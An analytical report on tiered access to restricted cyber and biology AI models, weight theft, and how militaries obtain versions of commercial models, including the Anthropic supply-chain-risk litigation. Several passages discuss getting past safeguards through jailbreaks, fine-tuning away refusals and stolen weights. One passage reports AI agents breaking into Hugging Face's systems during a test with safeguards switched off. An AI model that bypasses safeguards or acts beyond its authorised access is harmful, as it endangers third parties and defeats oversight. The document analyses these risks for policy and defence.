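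The two models' abilities were much closer. GPT-5.6 Cyber did better at turning known flaws into working exploits. Sol did better on a harder exploit test at its standard length and on a test of finding and reporting flaws, where OpenAI attributes Sol's lead to the Cyber model's shorter reports. The gap also looks modest in the next generation. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent on the ExploitGym test, and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score as 42.4 per cent, though the two runs may have used different settings.

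Biology shows a similar pattern. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2 per cent on a test of real laboratory work, compared with 55.8 per cent for the general GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 scored higher on a test of virology troubleshooting, which OpenAI had not specifically trained the Rosalind model to do. An anonymous user who got past GPT-5.5's safeguards could therefore get about as much virology knowledge from it as a laboratory gets from the restricted model.

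These tiers therefore depend mainly on refusals and classifiers, which have improved. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Removing the knowledge from the public version would add another barrier, and removable modules like GRAM's might eventually make that affordable.

### Fine-tuning and access to weights

In their programme rules, Anthropic and OpenAI describe access through chat, coding tools, programming interfaces and cloud platforms. Neither company offers approved users a way to fine-tune the restricted models or a copy of the weights. The rules don't explicitly ban fine-tuning, so a private agreement to allow it is conceivable, though OpenAI is already closing its self-serve fine-tuning service.

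The companies also limit what approved security firms can pass on. A firm in OpenAI's partner scheme can use a restricted model on a client's behalf but cannot give the client access to it, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, and clients receive only finished work, such as a report or a repaired program.

Approved users get fewer refusals, but like other users who can only send prompts, they can't change the weights, so they can't carry out relearning attacks. The greater dangers are that someone misuses an approved account or steals the weights.

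### Misused accounts and stolen weights

An intruder who takes over an approved account, or a dishonest employee who already has one, can ask dangerous questions until somebody notices. The company can then close the account, but it can't take back the answers. Both companies try to make takeovers harder. Starting December 15, 2026, for example, Anthropic will no longer let Defense Access customers use long-lived access keys, which an intruder could steal and keep using.

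Some of the protections depend on trusting applicants. Those seeking Red Team Access attest that they carry out background checks and control their employees' devices, and the rules contain no mention of Anthropic inspecting these arrangements. Background checks also can't reveal what an employee will do later. Seat limits reduce the number of people who could misuse access, and a company can use logs to trace what happened, but it may have less evidence if a customer is exempt from data retention.

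Theft of the weights would be far more serious. A thief would avoid the identity checks and logs as well as the classifiers, and could train away the refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model. If the general and specialised models are as close in ability as they appear in tests, stealing GPT-6 Astra would be nearly as useful to an attacker as stealing GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI increased its protection of Astra's weights during development. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Encryption protects stored copies, but a company generally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a skilled intruder or an insider could still steal them. Running a leading model also takes expensive hardware, which would stop many thieves but not a state.

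### The US government's restrictions in June 2026

For part of June 2026, the US government influenced who could use the newest models. Early that month, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. Anthropic then released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but took both offline days later to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic may have withdrawn the models for all users because a company can't easily tell the nationality of everyone who uses a public chatbot.

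On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5 remained offline (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The public therefore could not use the safer version, even though a few vetted users could use the one with fewer safeguards. Officials may have trusted checks on users more than they trusted classifiers. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, said almost nobody in the field saw a factual basis for the action against Fable.

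On the same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers at the government's request. AsiaOne reports that the Trump administration approved these customers, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) mentions only that the company had told the government about their participation. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. In its July system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argued that broad access would improve security because the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks.

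Both restrictions were temporary. Sol and later Fable models are now available to ordinary customers, although the US government still takes part in reviews for Anthropic's highest tier. The episode shows that a government can impose an access tier within days on a model that a company runs itself. The same restriction would have had little effect on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

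### What the public record shows

Public sources document the access rules and approved users' results fairly well. By June, Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws with Mythos Preview. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic's own scan of open-source software flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers checked 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical in severity and confirmed more than 90 per cent of them.

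The companies disclose much less about how well they control access. Their programme rules give no figures for applications rejected, accounts suspended or misuse detected. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of people, but the plan does not show how many it eventually approved. Even complete figures would leave out misuse the companies missed, so a low count of detected misuse could reflect honest users or poor detection.

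In 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Access tiers that verify customers were irrelevant because the agents were acting inside the developer's own test.

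There seems to be no public case of someone stealing a restricted model's weights, so estimates of how quickly a company would notice a theft and how much harm the thief could do still rely on judgement.

### Arguments for and against tiers

One argument for access tiers is that ordinary safeguards obstruct legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. A company that verifies users can loosen the safeguards for these defenders without loosening them for attackers.

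Tiers can also give defenders a head start. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six or seven months in cybersecurity, as Barry estimates, they would catch up with Mythos Preview around October or November 2026. Defenders can use that time to find flaws, but they also have to fix them, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now the number of people available to check reports and repair software. The head start helps less if repairs take longer than those few months.

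Critics object that the rules favour large, established organisations. Independent researchers can get Daybreak Blue or Defense Access but can't apply for the higher tiers, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic said it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to give up access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but an honest applicant, such as a hospital, can do little about its country's laws.

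Privacy is harder to reconcile with monitoring. Users hand over identity documents, and the company may keep prompts that describe unrepaired flaws or unpublished drug research, all of which would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which should reduce the risk while keeping the records as evidence.

Tiers also give their operators a lot of power. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee access even to paying customers. Both sell security products, so they may have to decide whether a competitor gets their best models. Government involvement doesn't necessarily make the decisions fairer. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing companies in June with "No law. No process. No oversight." A rejected applicant to Anthropic's programme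 can try again after seven days, but the rules don't offer an appeal outside the company. An independent appeal, along with published figures on rejections, would address much of this objection without weakening the checks.

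## Separating military from civilian models

Armed forces also buy restricted versions of AI models, often from companies that sell closely related models to the public. The developer might want to keep military abilities out of the civilian version, and the military might want its systems to have little in common with a product anyone can study. How far either can succeed depends on how much the two versions really differ.

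### Military versions of commercial models

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, runs GenAI.mil, a portal where its staff can use commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the department added ChatGPT Mil from OpenAI and Grok for Government from Elon Musk's AI company. By then the portal had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

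Much of the work is ordinary office work. The Department of War lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for ChatGPT Mil, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) mentions filling out travel forms. The portal is cleared for sensitive but not classified information.

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes the product as a custom version of ChatGPT. It runs on government cloud servers with built-in safeguards "supporting all lawful uses", and OpenAI does not train its public models on the data that staff enter. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the department's mentions extra military training. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists features of Grok for Government, such as reasoning modes and saved projects, that change how staff use the model without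 adding to its knowledge. One defence official told Nextgov, for *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for writing, and a civilian user might have the same preference.

There is less public information about models on classified networks. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply them. In May the department announced agreements with more companies, but not Anthropic. DW, the German broadcaster, counted seven companies, while The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* counted eight, including Oracle. A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that only some of the companies had active contracts. One of the companies, the start-up Reflection, makes open models, so the military could remove the models' refusals without the company's help.

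Under the terms OpenAI describes in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it provides its models only through the cloud, so they do not run on devices such as drones. It keeps control of its safeguards, including classifiers it can update, and its staff with security clearances work alongside the military. OpenAI writes that it does not supply models with their "guardrails off", and that other AI companies have reduced their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies.

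The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of heavily redacted contract documents that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. The documents cover the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies could receive military test datasets and briefings on missions. All four contracts describe future "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A later amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work inside military commands.

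A companion article, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), describes a document that lists "OpenAI Mission Models", models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", among the things OpenAI had to deliver. OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement. The department now says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI. The agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text.

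The public record shows that the military and civilian models are hosted differently and that the department wanted fewer refusals, but not how far it succeeded in getting them. It is unclear whether the military versions contain different knowledge, because "refinement" could mean fine-tuning on military material or adjusting refusals and instructions. The published descriptions don't mention any company removing military knowledge from its civilian model.

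### The dispute over who sets the restrictions

The best-known conflict over a military model concerned how it could be used much more than what it knew. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the appeals court's account. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

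On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. In a memorandum explaining the reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's refusal, its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", and an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the incident raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

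The government had relied on two different laws, and two courts reached different results. On August 27 a federal judge in California set aside one of the designations. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record as "slim" and notes that the government had banned defence contractors from all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

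The dispute over the other designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed worried about the technology itself. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas calling the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box".

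On September 25 those two judges upheld the designation over the third's dissent. They read the 2018 law to cover the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function. The supplier's motives are irrelevant under this reading, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. On this view, a developer's ordinary influence over its next model can be a security risk.

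Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the law's other examples, such as "sabotage", suggest that it targets deliberate subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words suggest a narrower target.

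Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, takes the government's side for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, arguing that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses. The argument has some merit, since a commander can hardly plan around software that may refuse an order. But any supplier that trains new versions has similar influence. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", yet it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. In practice, OpenAI differed from Anthropic in accepting that contract term. The majority itself found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing the term and not for its public views on AI regulation.

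On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it.

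Even the designations did not create separate military and civilian versions of Claude; they restricted certain uses of the same model. In the California case, government lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. Contractors could even use an ordinary licensed copy to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website.

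### The argument for insulating military systems

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that national security may require a more thorough separation of military from civilian models. They think the debate about dual-use AI focuses too much on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are more concerned about intelligence, surveillance and target selection, because militaries already use AI for these.

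Part of their argument is about personal data. Commercial models train on large amounts of information about private individuals, which the companies scrape from the web or buy from brokers. Because the models are widely available, an adversary can use them to help find, track or target people. Khlaaf and colleagues think no existing method can reliably prevent this. They cite research in which unlearning a person's record made it easier for an attacker to reconstruct it. They point to Israeli targeting systems in Gaza as a precedent for the harm. Those systems relied on error-prone predictions from personal data, although they were not language models.

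Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that using commercial models makes the military itself easier to attack. An adversary can practise on the public version, and an attack that works there may also work on a military version built from it. Someone could also plant text on the web for a company to train on, or corrupt the model through the people paid to rate its answers. Armed forces normally require traceability for critical systems, meaning a record of every component and how it was made, which nobody can produce for a model trained on billions of web pages. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for "operational use cases".

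They conclude that military AI and personal data may have to be kept separate from commercial models. They want governments to assess whether a model built only for the military, without commercial sources, is feasible and more accurate. They don't present this as a complete answer, because such a model would still make mistakes, and an adversary who could observe its outputs might still extract information from it.

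The argument about traceability has held up well. It applies equally to the models on GenAI.mil, and the experiments on unlearning support the claim that removing knowledge from a finished model is hard. But the paper goes too far in calling limits on releasing weights futile. The attacks it cites recover some of the training data or part of a model, or train an imitation on its answers, which gives an attacker much less than stealing the complete weights would.

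The two parts of the argument also need different remedies. A model built only for the military would address its security, but not the personal data in the models that everyone else uses. Khlaaf and colleagues want companies to leave that data out of commercial training, which is a form of data filtering.

Khlaaf also objects to leaving companies in charge, and told The Intercept in September 2026 that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that belong to states. The appeals court's majority had a related concern about dependence on a supplier. But the department responded by replacing one commercial model with several others, which did not reduce the problem of traceability.

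### Telling military and civilian models apart

Separation can also matter to a country's rivals. A state that sees another building tanks knows roughly what they are for, but a large language model could be used in hospitals or to plan an invasion. In *The GPT Dilemma*, written at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) argues that this ambiguity could lead states to misread one another and escalate. The paper uses the term "distinguishability" for how easily one state can tell another's civilian uses of a technology from its military ones.

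Hickey rates the parts of an AI system by how easily their military and civilian uses can be told apart. Algorithms score very low, data low and computing power low to medium, because the same inputs serve both purposes. Software scores medium and military hardware high. Hardware is easier to tell apart because it can have obvious limits that a general model lacks. The American Aegis system, for example, can intercept short- and medium-range missiles but would do poorly against longer-range ones, so by deploying it the United States could signal that it was defending against Iran and not Russia.

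Fine-tuning makes military and civilian models harder to separate, because a state can train a model for civilian purposes and later convert it to military use at a small fraction of the original cost. An inspector would learn more from the fine-tuning data than from the much larger and more general pre-training data, but only if the state handed over all the fine-tuning data. Weights also fit into fairly small files, and a state could replace the software in a weapon soon after an inspection.

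Hickey expresses the link between civilian and military progress as a ratio:

conversion rate = y / x

Here x is the percentage improvement in civilian capability and y is the resulting percentage improvement in military capability. If a model becomes 20 per cent better at civilian work and this makes the armed forces 2 per cent more capable, the rate is 0.1. When the rate is near 1, every civilian advance is also a military one, and the two are hard to tell apart.

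In 2024 Hickey judged the rate low because armed forces made little use of these models. That judgement now looks outdated, because more than half of the Pentagon's workforce uses GenAI.mil and several companies have agreed to put models on classified networks. Nobody has measured the rate for fighting ability, which is harder to estimate because the best-documented uses are in offices.

One proposed remedy is a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", under which states would test one another's models. It is named after a treaty that let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. States could also develop more specialised military models, so that their purpose is easier to recognise, or agree to limit weapons instead of models. Hickey considers limits on weapons more workable. That seems right, because inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could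 count missiles and check serial numbers, and no comparable check exists for model weights. But limits on weapons wouldn't cover surveillance or planning, which may need only a computer.

The two papers support separation for different reasons, which can conflict. A military model built in secret from traceable parts might satisfy Khlaaf and colleagues, but rival states would know less about it than about a commercial model, which they can test themselves.

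### The case for shared models

Supporters of shared models argue mainly that the best models are commercial. OpenAI justifies its agreement by saying that the US military needs strong models because potential adversaries are also adopting AI. The White House's AI Action Plan, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, says the country must "aggressively adopt AI" in its armed forces to keep its military lead.

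Civilian customers now pay for most AI progress. Hickey contrasts this with the early chip industry, where a company like Fairchild Semiconductor received up to 95 per cent of its revenue from the military or NASA. A government that wanted its own general model would have to match commercial companies' spending or accept a weaker model. It would also have to keep paying, since commercial models improve every few months.

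Shared models are also easier to replace. A War Department official told Vincent that the department wants to avoid depending on one supplier, and GenAI.mil offers models from three. When the department excluded Claude, it could turn to other companies that already sold similar products. A single model built for the military would make the department dependent on one source again, although the government would control that project.

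Sharing a model between civilians and the military may also make it safer, though this is an inference that no source has tested. Millions of civilian users may expose faults that a small group of cleared testers would miss, and a company that fixes a fault for the public can fix it for the military too. But public access also helps attackers find faults to exploit, as Khlaaf and colleagues point out. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. A widely tested commercial product is a good choice for filling in a travel form, but a mistake or hidden weakness matters far more when a model helps choose targets.

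### Three ways to keep them apart

A developer could separate its military and civilian models through contracts and hosting, as companies do now. It could also train two models and filter restricted text out of the civilian model's training data. Or it could train one model that stores restricted subjects in modules and delete those modules from the civilian version, as with GRAM.

The table compares these methods. Nobody has published a test of military and civilian versions of a model separated by filtering or modules, so the entries for those two methods are inferences from the experiments on virology, cybersecurity and other stand-ins.

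| | Contract and hosting | Separately filtered models | One model with removable modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a civilian user could restore by fine-tuning | Anything behind a refusal | Mostly what the user's own data teach | Similar to filtering, if the modules are gone |
| What a leak would expose | Nearly everything, from either version | Little from the civilian model, everything from the military one | Little from the civilian files, everything from the developer's full copy |
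| Who could verify the separation | The company and cleared officials | Anyone with the civilian weights could test them, but only the developer could check the training text | Anyone with the civilian weights could test them, but only the operator could check a hosted model's settings |

If only contract terms and hosting separate the military model from the civilian one, the civilian model contains the same knowledge, apart from anything the company added for the military. Only refusals and classifiers keep civilian users from getting that knowledge. These may be enough if the company never lets civilian customers fine-tune the model and never loses its weights, but they protect almost nothing in an open-weight model.

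Filtering may work better for some military subjects than for virology. Someone who wants to restore a filtered model's knowledge of virology can collect published papers to fine-tune it on. Classified material is much harder to get, so a civilian model that never trained on it would be very unlikely to reveal it after fine-tuning. This advantage doesn't extend to field manuals and other military writing on the public web. It also shrinks if a capable model can infer the missing facts from its training data.

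Modules should offer similar protection for less computing power, but Roland and colleagues tested GRAM only against weak attacks. GRAM's core also learned from some of the restricted text, which would be a serious drawback for classified material. Some of that material might end up in the civilian version unless the developer froze the core while training on it and accepted a weaker model.

A LoRA adapter, added to a finished model, might suit classified material better. The armed forces could train it on their own network and never give it to the company. The civilian model would contain none of what the adapter learned, because the civilian model's training ended before the adapter existed. A thief who took the adapter would still need the matching base model, but anyone can download that if its weights are open. No published study has tried this with military data.

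A leak of the fullest version would be damaging under all three methods. Separation only limits what someone gets from the civilian version, and it makes the military version harder to guard if that model contains something the civilian one lacks. When the separation is by contract or hosting, the company and the government may also both keep copies of nearly the same weights, so a thief can choose the less protected one.

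### Who could check the separation

Outsiders can check very little of the present arrangement. In March, The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had released only snippets of its contract, so nobody could confirm the limits the company described. The February 27 amendment includes a section on "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The documents The Intercept received about Google's and xAI's equivalent agreements contain no such section.

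OpenAI argues that cloud hosting lets it verify that its limits are followed, because it runs the classifiers. This is an advantage over giving the military a copy of the weights, but it depends on what the company's classifiers and cleared staff can monitor, and on whether the company is willing to act against a large customer. Suppliers don't always know how the military uses their models. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

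Employees and legislators have more difficulty seeing how the military uses AI. The Miami Herald reported that hundreds of Google workers urged their chief executive to refuse classified work, partly because harmful uses could happen without their knowledge. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, writes that Congress and the public often can't see whether military AI systems follow the laws of war. It also questions whether the Pentagon gets enough data from companies to check systems that the companies consider proprietary.

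A civilian model without the knowledge would be easier to check. If the weights were public, independent researchers could test the model on the restricted subjects, fine-tune it and test it again, as they do with unlearned models. They could not prove that the knowledge was absent, but it would be reassuring if strong attacks failed to recover it. They would learn nothing about the military version, which would stay on a classified network, so a rival state worried about that version would be no better informed.

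The appeals court's ruling complicates the use of modules. Anthropic told the court that it had no remote kill switch for Claude, but a company that hosted a military model and could switch off its cyber operations module would have something close to one. Under the majority's reading of the law, good motives would not protect the company. A military customer would probably insist on its own full copy with every module in place, which would create another set of weights to steal. This is an inference from the ruling's logic, since no court has considered such a case.

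### Which subjects could become modules

All three methods require a developer to distinguish military from civilian knowledge, which is much harder for some subjects than for others. In the following example, a developer is preparing a civilian version of a model that its military customer uses for four kinds of work. The last column is inference, since nobody has tested this split.

| Subject | Specialist content | General abilities the work needs | Could it be a removable domain? |
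|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related science | Papers on pathogens, toxic chemicals or nuclear physics | Ordinary science, planning and correcting experiments | Plausibly, with some loss of neighbouring science |
| Cyber operations | Known software flaws and methods of attack | Programming, planning, using software tools | Only in part |
| Surveillance analysis | Personal data, military images | Comparing records, spotting patterns, summarising | Not the skill, but perhaps some of the data |
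| Logistics | Inventories and military procedures | Scheduling, arithmetic, paperwork | No |

Weapons-related science is the best candidate because much of it consists of specific facts from a fairly small literature. Roland and colleagues built GRAM modules for two such subjects, virology and nuclear physics. The civilian version would probably still lose some ordinary biology, as Jin and colleagues' models did. A vaccine laboratory might therefore need the military version, or a third version between the two.

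Cyber operations combine specialist facts with skills that civilian programmers use every day. GRAM had a cybersecurity module too, but a model that predicts security papers badly may still be able to break into a computer. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, weak general skills limited the model more than a lack of hacking training did. A developer could delete the lists of known flaws, but a model that programs well might still find new ones. Removing its programming skill would ruin the civilian product.

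Surveillance analysis depends even less on specialist knowledge. A model that can sort customer complaints by topic and urgency can probably do the same with intercepted messages, and Hickey similarly describes a customer-support model that analysts could use for intelligence work. Leaving personal data out of training, as Khlaaf and colleagues propose, would stop a model from recalling facts about private people, but an analyst could still paste in a file about them.

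Logistics involves almost no knowledge that would need to be removed from a civilian model, because armies can move ammunition between depots with the same methods retailers use to move stock between warehouses. An army wants to protect the list of what it has and where, and it can keep that list on its own servers while using the same model as everybody else. Contract terms and hosting arrangements are good enough to protect the list, and the department includes logistics among its listed uses for ChatGPT Mil.

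Anthropic's two prohibitions also cover uses that depend mostly on general abilities. Mass surveillance requires a model that can read and compare many records, and autonomous weapons rely on planning and recognition, which have many civilian uses. A version of Claude without those abilities would hardly have been useful to the Pentagon for intelligence analysis, so removing knowledge was never likely to resolve the dispute.

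Running a model only in the cloud can rule out some of these uses. OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because the models run only in the cloud, and a drone that loses its connection would indeed lose access to the model. But a cloud model can still help choose targets before a drone takes off. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude to identify targets in Iran after Hegseth had ordered the military to stop using it.
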